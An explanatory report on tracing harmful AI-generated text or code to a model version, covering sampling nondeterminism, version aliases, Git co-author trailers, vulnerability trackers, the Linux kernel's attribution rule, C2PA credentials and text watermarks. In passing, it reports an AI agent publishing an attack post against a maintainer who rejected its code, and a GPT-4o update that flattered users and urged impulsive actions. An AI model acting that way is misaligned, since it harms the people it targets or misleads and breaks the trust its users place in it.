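# Tracing a harmful text or program to the AI model version that produced it

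## What has to be established to trace a harm to a model version

A large language model is a program that produces text or computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies release new versions every few weeks or months, and people use them to write articles, software and messages. Some of this output does harm, such as an article that quotes someone as saying something they never said, or a faulty program that loses its users' money. Tracing such an artifact (the text, program or file in which the harm appears) means working out which model produced it and, where possible, which version.

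The person trying to trace a harm is often a third party who neither prompted the model nor runs it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, was in that position twice within days in February 2026. After he declined a code change from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent (a model running with its own tools and accounts), a long post attacking him appeared on the agent's blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked "ChatGPT or similar" for quotes and that the tool had invented them when it could not open his page. He could not establish more than that from the article itself.

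### How one prompt gives many texts

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole step. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. If one token is twice as probable as another at *T* = 1, it is four times as probable at *T* = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

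The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks fast with length. If each token in a 300-token paragraph had a probability of one half, the paragraph had a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, even for the model that wrote it. Asking the model again is therefore very unlikely to reproduce a long artifact word for word.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the randomness from a model's output, although it should in theory. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the results of running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on one version of Qwen, an openly available model family. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992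 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and they split further after that.

The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, while one that subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1 gets 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same sensitivity to batch size, and also to the number and type of processors.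 The exact wording of an artifact can therefore depend on how busy the server was when the model generated it.

An investigator cannot rule out a version just because it fails to reproduce a text. Reproducing a short, ordinary sentence also does not prove that the version was the source, since other versions may well produce the same sentence.

### Provider, family, version, name and product

"ChatGPT wrote it" conflates several things that an investigator has to distinguish. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model, in this case OpenAI. A model family is a provider's set of related models, such as GPT or Claude. A model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces, released under its own identifier. The public name is the label that users see, and it may refer to different versions over time. The product combines the model with a system prompt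 (standing instructions that the company places before each conversation), tools such as web search, and sometimes a router that sends each request to one of several models.

How precisely a model name identifies a version depends on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID stands for one unchanging set of weights, and a new version gets a new ID. For models before the 4.6 generation, however, Anthropic also accepts short aliases such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", which points to the most recent dated version. Google offers stable names, which "usually don't change", and "latest" names, which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Even a specific name may refer to different systems over time. On 25 September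 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made the model worse at understanding images. A web page that GPT-6 Sol built from a screenshot on 23 September therefore came from a worse system than one it built on 26 September, although the identifier was the same.

The best-documented case of behaviour changing under one name is GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, each involving new training. One of them began rolling out on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, and it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system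 prompt to soften the effect, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Suppose someone took bad advice from "GPT-4o" that week and pasted it into a letter to a relative. The advice may have come from the older weights, the new weights, or the new weights under an altered system prompt. The letter's date rules out some versions but may not identify the right one, because some users had the old version and others the new one while OpenAI was rolling out the update and while it was withdrawing it. OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before launch.

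The product can change the output while the version stays put. In spring 2026 users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* puts this down to three changes:

- a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering (4 March to 7 April);
- a bug that threw away the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour (26 March to 10 April);
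- a line in the system prompt capping the length of replies, part of a set of prompt changes that hurt coding quality (16 to 20 April).

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The version name alone is therefore not enough to identify the source of a faulty program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote on 1 April, because the source also depends on whether the user was working in Claude Code or through the API.

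Faults can also come from the infrastructure that serves the model. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic can slightly alter a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. Some products are also designed to use more than one model. OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live-1, for instance, can hold a conversation while a second model, which need not be OpenAI's, does the reasoning.

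### The chain of claims

To say that a model version caused a harm is to make five claims, and each needs its own proof.

| Claim | Evidence that would prove it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | The user's admission, or a session record containing generated text | Whose model it was |
| It was this provider's model | Account records that tie the session to the provider | Which version ran |
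| It was this version | A request log with the time and the fixed model identifier | Which parts of the artifact the model wrote |
| The harmful part came from it | The model's raw output, compared with the drafts and the published text | Whether another version or a person would have done the same |
| The version made the harm more likely | Many runs of the same prompt and settings on this version and on an alternative, with more harmful outputs from this one | Who is answerable in law |

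The first three are levels of attribution, from coarse to fine, and researchers treat them as different problems. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists three separate tasks: telling AI code from human code, spotting code that a person and a model wrote together, and naming the model. On the last task, the paper's classifier distinguished C programs written by GPT-4.1 from those written by GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, which shows that close relatives within a model family can differ measurably. But every program in that test came from one of those two models, while a text or program found in the world may have come from neither.

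Proof at a finer level also establishes the coarser ones, but not the reverse. For example, a log that shows the model version also shows the provider. Identifying the version, even with certainty, provides no evidence about the last two claims.

The false quotations in Ars Technica show why each link has to be established separately. Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, said in a statement published by Aftermath that he first tried to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that he also said he and his co-author had written the text of the article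 themselves.

On that account, two providers' models were used in the work, but only one produced the harmful passage. A genuine record of Edwards's Claude Code session would have pointed to the wrong company. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists both tools together as the AI system involved and attributes the harm to hallucination, a model's invention of false content. Edwards's account also allows for a more ordinary human error. If he asked ChatGPT to explain the post and it summarised the post in its own words, the model may have done nothing wrong, and the error came when he copied the summary and put it in quotation marks. Choosing between these explanations would require the prompt and the reply. Neither Edwards nor the OECD gives a model version, so the third claim remains unresolved,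 and without it nobody can test the fifth.

When a record does name a version, readers can make the opposite mistake and treat the last claim as proved along with the third. The OECD monitor's entry on a loss at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, is titled *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*. The title attributes the loss to AI because Claude Opus 4.6 co-authored the faulty code, but the text states that a human developer could have made the same error.

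### Who holds which evidence

The evidence for the five claims lies with different people, and the injured person usually has the least of it.

The user has the prompt, the replies and the visible settings, if they kept them, and these records can be extensive. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo based an outside audit of Claude Code on 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She showed that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and the symptoms closely matched those that Anthropic later explained. Few users keep such files, though, and a user who knows the product may still not know which version answered.

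A publisher holds drafts and editing history and can question its own staff, but it also has reasons to say little. Ars Technica's editor, Ken Fisher, attributed the quotations only to "an AI tool" in a note, and Edwards was the one who named ChatGPT. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates Fisher's note to 15 February, two days after Ars Technica published the article containing the quotations.

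Only the provider can say with authority which weights a model name referred to at a given hour, which users were in a test group and what the system prompt contained. But it has no general way of knowing where a reply ends up after it leaves the servers, such as in a newspaper article. It can also be slow to work out how its own systems behaved in the past. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, partly because two unrelated internal experiments kept staff from seeing it.

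The third party has the artifact, its date, and whatever the others choose to disclose. For the attack post, Shambaugh had only the logs of the agent's public actions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said that they had switched between models from several providers so that no one company had the full picture. They also published the file of instructions that defined the agent's personality, which Shambaugh could not verify and which the agent had been free to rewrite. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person had written the post or prompted it by hand. These estimates concern who was behind the post, and he had no evidence of which model wrote it.

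An investigator starts with the evidence the artifact carries, since examining it needs nobody's permission. They first check provenance records, such as the line naming a co-author at the end of a code change. They then test for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider may have placed in the word choices, and consider whether such a mark can identify a version at all. Next they examine the style of the text or code and compare the artifact with candidate models that still run. Editing and mixing weaken all of this evidence, so the investigator then asks providers for the logs and detectors that only the providers hold. The investigator can then weigh the results together, including the chance of naming the wrong model, and only after that ask whether the version caused the harm.

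## Provenance records attached to code and files

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that stores every change to a project as a commit. Each commit records the changed lines, an author, a date, a message and a link to the previous commit. Anyone who downloads a public project normally gets this history with it, so a person harmed by a flaw in open-source software can often find the commit that introduced the flaw and check whether its author noted using AI.

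### From a flaw back to the commit that introduced it

Tracing a security flaw usually starts with the commit that fixed it. When someone finds a flaw in published software, they or the maintainers normally issue a public notice called an advisory. Many of these flaws also get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a shared catalogue. The advisory often links to the fixing commit, and the lines that commit changed or deleted show roughly where the flaw was.

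The investigator then runs `git blame` on the file as it stood just before the fix to find the last commit that changed each line. Suppose line 40 of a login file let in anyone who left the password empty, and a fix in June replaced that line. On the May version of the file, `git blame` shows that a commit of 3 March last changed line 40. The investigator reads the trailers, the structured lines at the end of that commit's message. One of them may be `Co-authored-by: Claude`, followed by an Anthropic email address.

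The last commit to change a line may not be the one that made it faulty. If a colleague had renamed a variable on line 40 in April, `git blame` would point to the colleague, and the investigator would have to run it again on the version before the rename. The command also can't trace a flaw that consists of missing code. If a program has no password check, the fix only adds lines, so there is no earlier line to trace. AI agents make mistakes of this kind. Hanqing Zhao, a graduate researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026), says an agent that builds something without authentication has produced a design flaw rather than a typo.

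### Vibe Security Radar

Zhao founded Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker that carries out this search on a large scale. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab has run it since May 2025. It processes each vulnerability in six tiers:

1. It loads all the advisories from two bulk collections, the Open Source Vulnerability database and the GitHub Advisory Database.
2. It follows the reference links in the US National Vulnerability Database to find commits and pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer reviews before accepting them).
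3. If it still has no fixing commit, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.
4. It copies the project and runs `git blame` on the lines that the fix changed, looking only at files that matter for security.
5. It checks each commit it finds for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author trailers, bot email addresses and set phrases in the message. It ignores older kinds of bot, such as Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies.
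6. A language model judges whether the AI-signed commit really introduced the flaw.

The last tier has two phases. In the first, the model reads the fix and identifies the type of vulnerability, its root cause and the files involved. These findings also determine where the fourth tier looks. In the second, the model judges whether each AI-signed commit introduced the flaw and sets out the chain of events. If it rates every commit as unrelated or unlikely, the tracker drops the case. Without this check, the tracker would count commits that only touched the same file.

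Georgia Tech SSLab warns that the verifying model for its *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, may misclassify borderline cases. The dashboard lists a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the verifier of its recent cases. Even a correct verdict shows only that the flaw arrived in a commit with an AI tool's signature, and a person may have typed the faulty line.

One of the dashboard's cases is CVE-2026-32021, a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. OpenClaw had a list of approved users for the messaging service Feishu, but it accepted a match on either a user's fixed ID or their display name, which users can change. An attacker could get past the check by setting their display name to an approved person's ID. The dashboard attributes the flaw to Claude Code. Its entries list the tool and the verifying model, but not the version of the model that wrote the code.

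The tracker found about 18 cases in the last seven months of 2025, then 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, for a total of 74. Georgia Tech classes 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high in severity. The dashboard later showed 78 cases up to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high. The amount of AI-written code was also growing, so the rise does not show that such code was becoming less safe. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao said Claude Code accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub and that its share was still climbing.

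The counts also do not show which tools are safer. Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao says this is mostly because it "always leaves a signature". GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which complete a line as the programmer types, leave no trace.

Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times what the tracker detects, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which had more than 300 security advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had removed most traces of the AI tools, so the lab could confirm only around 20 cases. Zhao is extrapolating from a few such projects, and OpenClaw may not be typical, so the range could be much too high or too low.

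Besides missing signatures, the method is limited by missing fixes, because it starts from a fixing commit. According to the dashboard, the lab had scanned 46,831 advisories, and 24% of them had a fix. The method could not examine the rest, whoever wrote the code.

### How precisely the records identify a version

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, reports that Claude Code adds a note to its commits by default. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for two forms of this note, a `Co-authored-by: Claude` trailer and a line stating that Claude Code generated the change. Neither form includes the model version. Some trailers do name the model, such as the one on the faulty Moonwell code, which names Claude Opus 4.6, and for that model the name identifies the version. But a trailer is ordinary text in the commit message,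 and whoever makes the commit can type, change or delete it.

Removing a trailer from a commit is harder to hide once the commit is public. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long number it computes from the commit's contents, including the message. Deleting a trailer therefore changes the hash of that commit and of every commit that follows it. Other people's copies of the project may still have the original, so an investigator who suspects someone has rewritten the history can compare it with an older copy.

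GitHub credits commits differently for its Copilot coding agent, which works in the background on GitHub's servers. The agent is listed as the author, and the person who gave it the task as the co-author. In *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, GitHub announced another trailer, `Agent-Logs-Url`, which links the commit to the full session log. The trailer does not name the model, but the log can help a reader understand why the agent made the change, which a co-author line does not show. Third parties can use the link only if they have access to the log.

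The most detailed format is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company behind the Cursor code editor. It stores a separate record for each change, and the record can name a model for each block of lines. Here is a shortened record in this format with invented values, for the login file in the example above:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7c9e6679-7425-40de-944b-e07fc1f90ae7",
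  "timestamp": "2026-03-03T10:12:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "4be1c09d..." },
  "tool": { "name": "cursor", "version": "2.4.0" },
  "files": [
    {
      "path": "src/login.ts",
      "conversations": [
        {
          "contributor": {
            "type": "ai",
            "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101"
          },
          "ranges": [
            {
              "start_line": 31,
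              "end_line": 58,
              "content_hash": "murmur3:5d41c2aa"
            }
          ]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

According to this record, the 1 November 2025 release of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote lines 31 to 58 of the file. To trace line 40, the investigator runs `git blame` to find the commit, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. The investigator should use the line's number at the time of the commit, since later edits may have moved it. The content hash is a short number computed from the text of the block. It still matches if someone moves the block to another file unchanged, but not if they edit the block.

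The format allows four types of contributor: human, AI, mixed and unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, so it doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote a particular faulty line.

How precisely a record identifies the version depends on what the tool writes in the `model_id` field. In Cursor's sample record, one file has a dated Claude identifier, which identifies a version, and another has "openai/gpt-4o", a public name that has covered several versions. The field is also optional, and a valid record can contain little more than a file name, a range of lines and the word "ai".

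Agent Trace is still at an early stage. The specification requires a two-part version number, such as "1.0", but its own samples use "0.1.0", so a program that enforced the rule would reject them. More importantly, Cursor leaves open where to store the records, so a company could keep them in a private database that nobody outside the company would see.

Cursor also leaves open what should happen when developers rewrite the history, for example by rebasing, which means replaying commits on top of a newer version of the project. Rebasing gives the commits new hashes, so a record that refers to an old hash then points to a commit no longer in the project's history. According to the specification's repository, Jujutsu, another version control system, avoids this problem because its change IDs stay the same through a rebase.

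### The Linux kernel's decision to drop the version

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, asked contributors for the model version and then stopped. The earlier text of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the project's official documentation, set out this format:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

In the example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, the last two items were optional programs for analysing code. Even this example left off the date at the end of the model's full identifier.

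On 1 July 2026, kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that the single word "LLM" replace the agent and version. He objected that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies and their proprietary models, and he could not see what anyone would do with the information. He also thought the rule was failing because most people outside the core contributors did not disclose their use of AI. He preferred to drop disclosure altogether, but accepted that a general tag would still prompt reviewers to look carefully.

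Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, said that, as he remembered the earlier discussions, the version data had two purposes. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. If a model turned out to be prone to a particular type of security flaw, they could find the code it had helped to write. He would not guess whether either use would ever prove practical.

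Corbet agreed that a rule everybody ignored was of little use, and said the project should either enforce it or drop it. He reported that 706 commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, had an Assisted-by tag, but nobody knew how many of the others had involved AI.

Poor compliance with tagging matters more for some uses of the data than for others. If one model version were known to often omit a security check, a search for its name would miss the untagged commits, but each commit it found would still be worth checking. Comparing how often different versions cause flaws is harder, because people who disclose their tools may differ from those who don't in how carefully they work and which models they use.

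Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement entirely, since the data was "flawed at best" and had no clear purpose. Laurent Pinchart, quoted in a reply by Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), thought that most people in the discussion cared more about how a contributor had used AI. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) showed that an agent could easily record this itself, with a tag such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Such a tag would help a reviewer decide what to check and could help an investigator work out which parts a model wrote, but it would not help them identify the model version.

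The kernel adopted Brauner's simpler wording. The final patch lists Layton as a reviewer, and according to its message, the aim is to record that a contributor used an LLM "without tracking which one". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged it on 20 August 2026, according to the Linux kernel's change log. The same batch of changes updated the script that checks new patches to match the new format. Linux 7.3, the first release with the change, came out on 18 October (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). The kernel's current guidance gives the format as `Assisted-by: LLM`, followed by any analysis tools.

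A tag in the new format is therefore evidence only that AI was involved. Commits from before the change keep whatever their authors wrote, so an investigator may still find a model version in older code. The commit also names a responsible person in its `Signed-off-by` line, which AI agents must not add. A human contributor uses that line to certify the right to submit the code and to take full responsibility for it.

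### Records that are missing

Khosravani and Mockus carried out the widest search for these traces, a census of more than 180 million code repositories (the stores that hold a project's files and history). They looked for commits from an agent's own account, signatures in commit messages, a tool's name added to the developer's name, and configuration files that set up an agent for a project.

Researchers found 850,157 commits up to the autumn of 2025 with a trace of Claude Code, but a search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. In most of the others, the trace was in the commit message. An investigator who checks only the author's name would therefore miss nearly all of these commits.

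Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit counts with AIDev, a separate collection of pull requests by five agents from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is by far the largest agent in one column and almost absent from the other. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to squash merges. An agent may make ten commits while working on a pull request. When a maintainer accepts the request with a squash merge, Git combines all ten into a single new commit, and the agent's name can disappear. Claude Code and Devin more often commit directly to the project, so their signatures survive.

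The evidence that a squash merge removes from the commit may still be in the pull request. AIDev found Codex in 84,704 repositories, while the search of commits recovered only 37 of them. An investigator who finds an unsigned commit should therefore check whether an agent opened the pull request behind it. If the maintainer keeps the trailers during a squash merge, the record becomes less precise, because one trailer covers the whole combined commit, including any lines that a person wrote.

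Some tools leave almost no trace in commits. In December 2024, GitHub Copilot had configuration files in 92,276 projects but left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. The high count for Copilot in the table comes from its autonomous agent, which identifies itself in its commits. A commit trailer may therefore show that Copilot's agent wrote a function, but a programmer could have accepted the same function from Copilot's inline suggestions without leaving a trailer.

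A configuration file is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone prepared a project for an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects between December 2025 and April 2026, and 63.6% of those projects also had at least one commit with a Claude signature. In the rest, people may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or not used it at all. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of the instruction files that projects write for agents, similarly warns that its counts of AI-marked commits cover only part of the AI-assisted work, because tools and projects differ in whether they add a marker.

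The share of AI-written code that has a record cannot be calculated from these figures, because that requires knowing how much AI-written code exists, including code without a trace. Khosravani and Mockus therefore treat their totals as a lower bound. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, also report strong signs of agent use that their methods did not detect. A commit without a trailer is thus weak evidence that a person wrote the code alone. An investigator can still look for signs in the code's style, which the Georgia Tech lab also plans to do next.

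### Records that are false

A trailer can also credit an AI with work it did not do. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, had an option to add Copilot as a co-author of a commit, which was off by default in March 2026. According to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, a change on 16 April switched it on for everyone. The editor then named Copilot as co-author even when Copilot had generated no code, and even for users who had disabled the editor's AI features.

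Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised for turning the feature on without enough checking. He said that testing had caught the bug but that the change had shipped anyway. The editor's developers turned the option off by default again. One user pointed out that the false credit could make a programmer look as if they had used an AI tool that their employer had not approved.

Turning the option off does not correct earlier commits. An investigator who finds Copilot listed as co-author on a commit from that period should ask which editor and settings the programmer used, and look for other evidence, such as a session log. Ordinary software added the false trailers under its default settings, so a record can be wrong even when no one was dishonest.

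Searches for signatures can also produce false matches. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 of their detections by hand. All the matches on an agent's own account were correct. For signatures in messages, 75.0% were correct in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data. For tool names attached to an author's name, the figures were 78.9% and 86.8%, and some of the errors came from people named Claude. An early search for the word "codex" also picked up commits unrelated to AI.

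These figures measure only whether the detector had found a real signature. The people checking the matches saw the commit message and a link to the project, so they could not have told a false Copilot trailer from Visual Studio Code from a true one. Real signatures also accompanied different amounts of AI work. Of 146 correct matches on message signatures, the checkers found seven commits that a person had written with an agent credited as co-author.

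### Signed credentials for files

Images, recordings and documents usually have no public history like that of a Git project. Their main provenance record is a signed credential in the format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards group that includes Adobe and Microsoft. The credential is a block of data normally stored inside the file. Unlike a commit trailer, it comes with a digital signature, which makes later changes detectable.

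The software that makes a file first writes a set of statements about it, for example that an AI model generated the file. It then computes a hash of the file's content and adds the hash to the statements. Finally, it signs the whole set with a private key that only the signer should hold. A certificate links that key to a company or other signer. Anyone who receives the file can use software to recompute the hash, verify the signature and check whether the certificate comes from a recognised issuer.

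If all the checks succeed, the file's content has not changed since the signing, and someone with the signer's key signed the statements. The statements can still be false. For example, if a company's software wrongly labelled a photograph as AI-generated, the credential would pass every check. A valid signature from a provider is still much better evidence than an unsigned trailer, because producing one requires the provider's key.

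A C2PA credential may not identify the model version. The format has a field for the software that carried out an action, with a name and an optional version number. The signer could enter a fixed model identifier there, or only a product name. A version number may refer to the application rather than the model's weights. A credential that names only ChatGPT would tie an image to OpenAI without showing which image model produced it.

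Credentials are also easy to lose in ordinary use. If someone opens a signed image in a program that does not support C2PA and saves it again, the new file may have no credential. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, and many websites strip extra data from uploaded pictures. Editing software that supports C2PA can preserve the record by adding a new credential for each edit and keeping the earlier one in the file's history. If another program changes the content but leaves the old credential in place, the hash no longer matches. This shows that the content changed after signing, but not who changed it.

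The loss is most serious for text. Suppose a provider's software produces a signed PDF report that contains an invented quotation, and a journalist copies the quotation into an article. The credential stays in the PDF, so the person misquoted would have to find that file before they could check the signature. Laws requiring providers to mark AI content may make credentials more common, but the credentials still would not follow a copied sentence. A mark has to be in the choice of words itself to survive copying.

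## Testing text for a provider's watermark

Someone with the right secret key can test a text for a watermark in its choice of words. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark at least some of their models' text, so a test may show whether one of their models was used in writing an article, even if the investigator has only the article.

### How a key steers the choice of words

A provider adds a watermark through the random draw that picks each token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". Either "grey" or "overcast" could come next, and normally a random number decides between them. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The number looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and preceding words always produce the same number.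 Someone with the key can therefore recompute the number at each position in the finished text and check whether the words fit those numbers more often than they would by chance.

The French AI company Mistral, which describes its own watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, compares this to tossing a coin. Suppose someone uses a secret number to generate a list of heads and tails. The list looks like a record of fair coin tosses, but anyone who knows the secret number can generate it again. A real coin would match 12 entries in a row only about once in 4,000 tries (2⁻¹²).

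A single word usually gives less evidence than the result of one coin toss, because a model rarely has two equally good options for the next word. The detector therefore has to add up small amounts of evidence from many words.

### The green list

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the green-list scheme, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues. For each new token, the software takes these steps:

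1. It combines the secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, *γ* (gamma), such as one half.
2. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, then turns the scores into probabilities as usual.
3. It draws a token at random and makes a new split for the next position.

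A word can be green after one token and red after another, so the scheme does not favour any word throughout the text.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists at every position and counts the green tokens. If nobody used the key to write the text, about a share *γ* of the tokens will be green by luck. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

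*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the total number of tokens tested (not the temperature, as in the earlier formula). The top of the fraction is the excess of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation in that count. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and *γ* is one half, the excess is 30 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. About one in 75,000 texts of this length without the watermark would have 130 or more green tokens.

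The tester chooses in advance how high *z* must be to count as a detection. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts and requires at least 117 green tokens in a 200-token text. Raising the threshold to 3.09 lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% and requires at least 122 green tokens, but it also misses more watermarked text.

These figures count every token as separate evidence, which is wrong for repeated phrases. The same key and the same preceding token always produce the same green list, so a phrase that occurs ten times provides little more evidence than one that occurs once. A detector that counted all ten could falsely report a watermark in a repetitive text.

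### Why length and freedom of choice matter

The table shows how the evidence grows with length if 65% of the tokens are green and *γ* is one half.

| Tokens tested | Green tokens | *z* | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | about 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | about 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |

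A text four times as long has twice the *z*, because the excess grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. An invented quotation of 40 tokens would therefore be hard to test by itself, even if a model produced every word.

The evidence also depends on how much choice the model had. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, one green and one red, and the bonus for green tokens is 2. If the model gives each a probability of 50%, the bonus raises the green token to 88%. If the model gives one token 99% and the other 1%, the bonus has little effect, and a red token that started at 99% still has a probability of 93%. Over many such lopsided positions, only about 53% of the tokens would be green, compared with 50% in unmarked text. A passage with only these positions would have to be about 125 times as long as one with only 50/50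 choices to give the same *z*.

Researchers measure this freedom of choice as entropy, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between 99% and 1% has about 0.08 bits. Where only one token is right, the entropy is close to zero, so a watermark has almost no choice to influence. Anthropic's examples are the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" and the number after "2 + 2 =". Exact quotations, names, dates and formulas have the same problem.

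The green-list scheme can also make mistakes more common. In the example with 99% and 1%, the bonus raises the average chance of the unlikely token from 1% to about 3.5%, even if that token is a mistake. Google and Anthropic use a different kind of watermark, which leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys.

### From Aaronson's proposal to SynthID-Text

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, designed a watermark of this kind at OpenAI in autumn 2022. He says in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that, as far as he knows, it was the first proposal for watermarking a language model, although he never published a paper on it. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the scheme, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to deploy it, mostly because they worried customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor.

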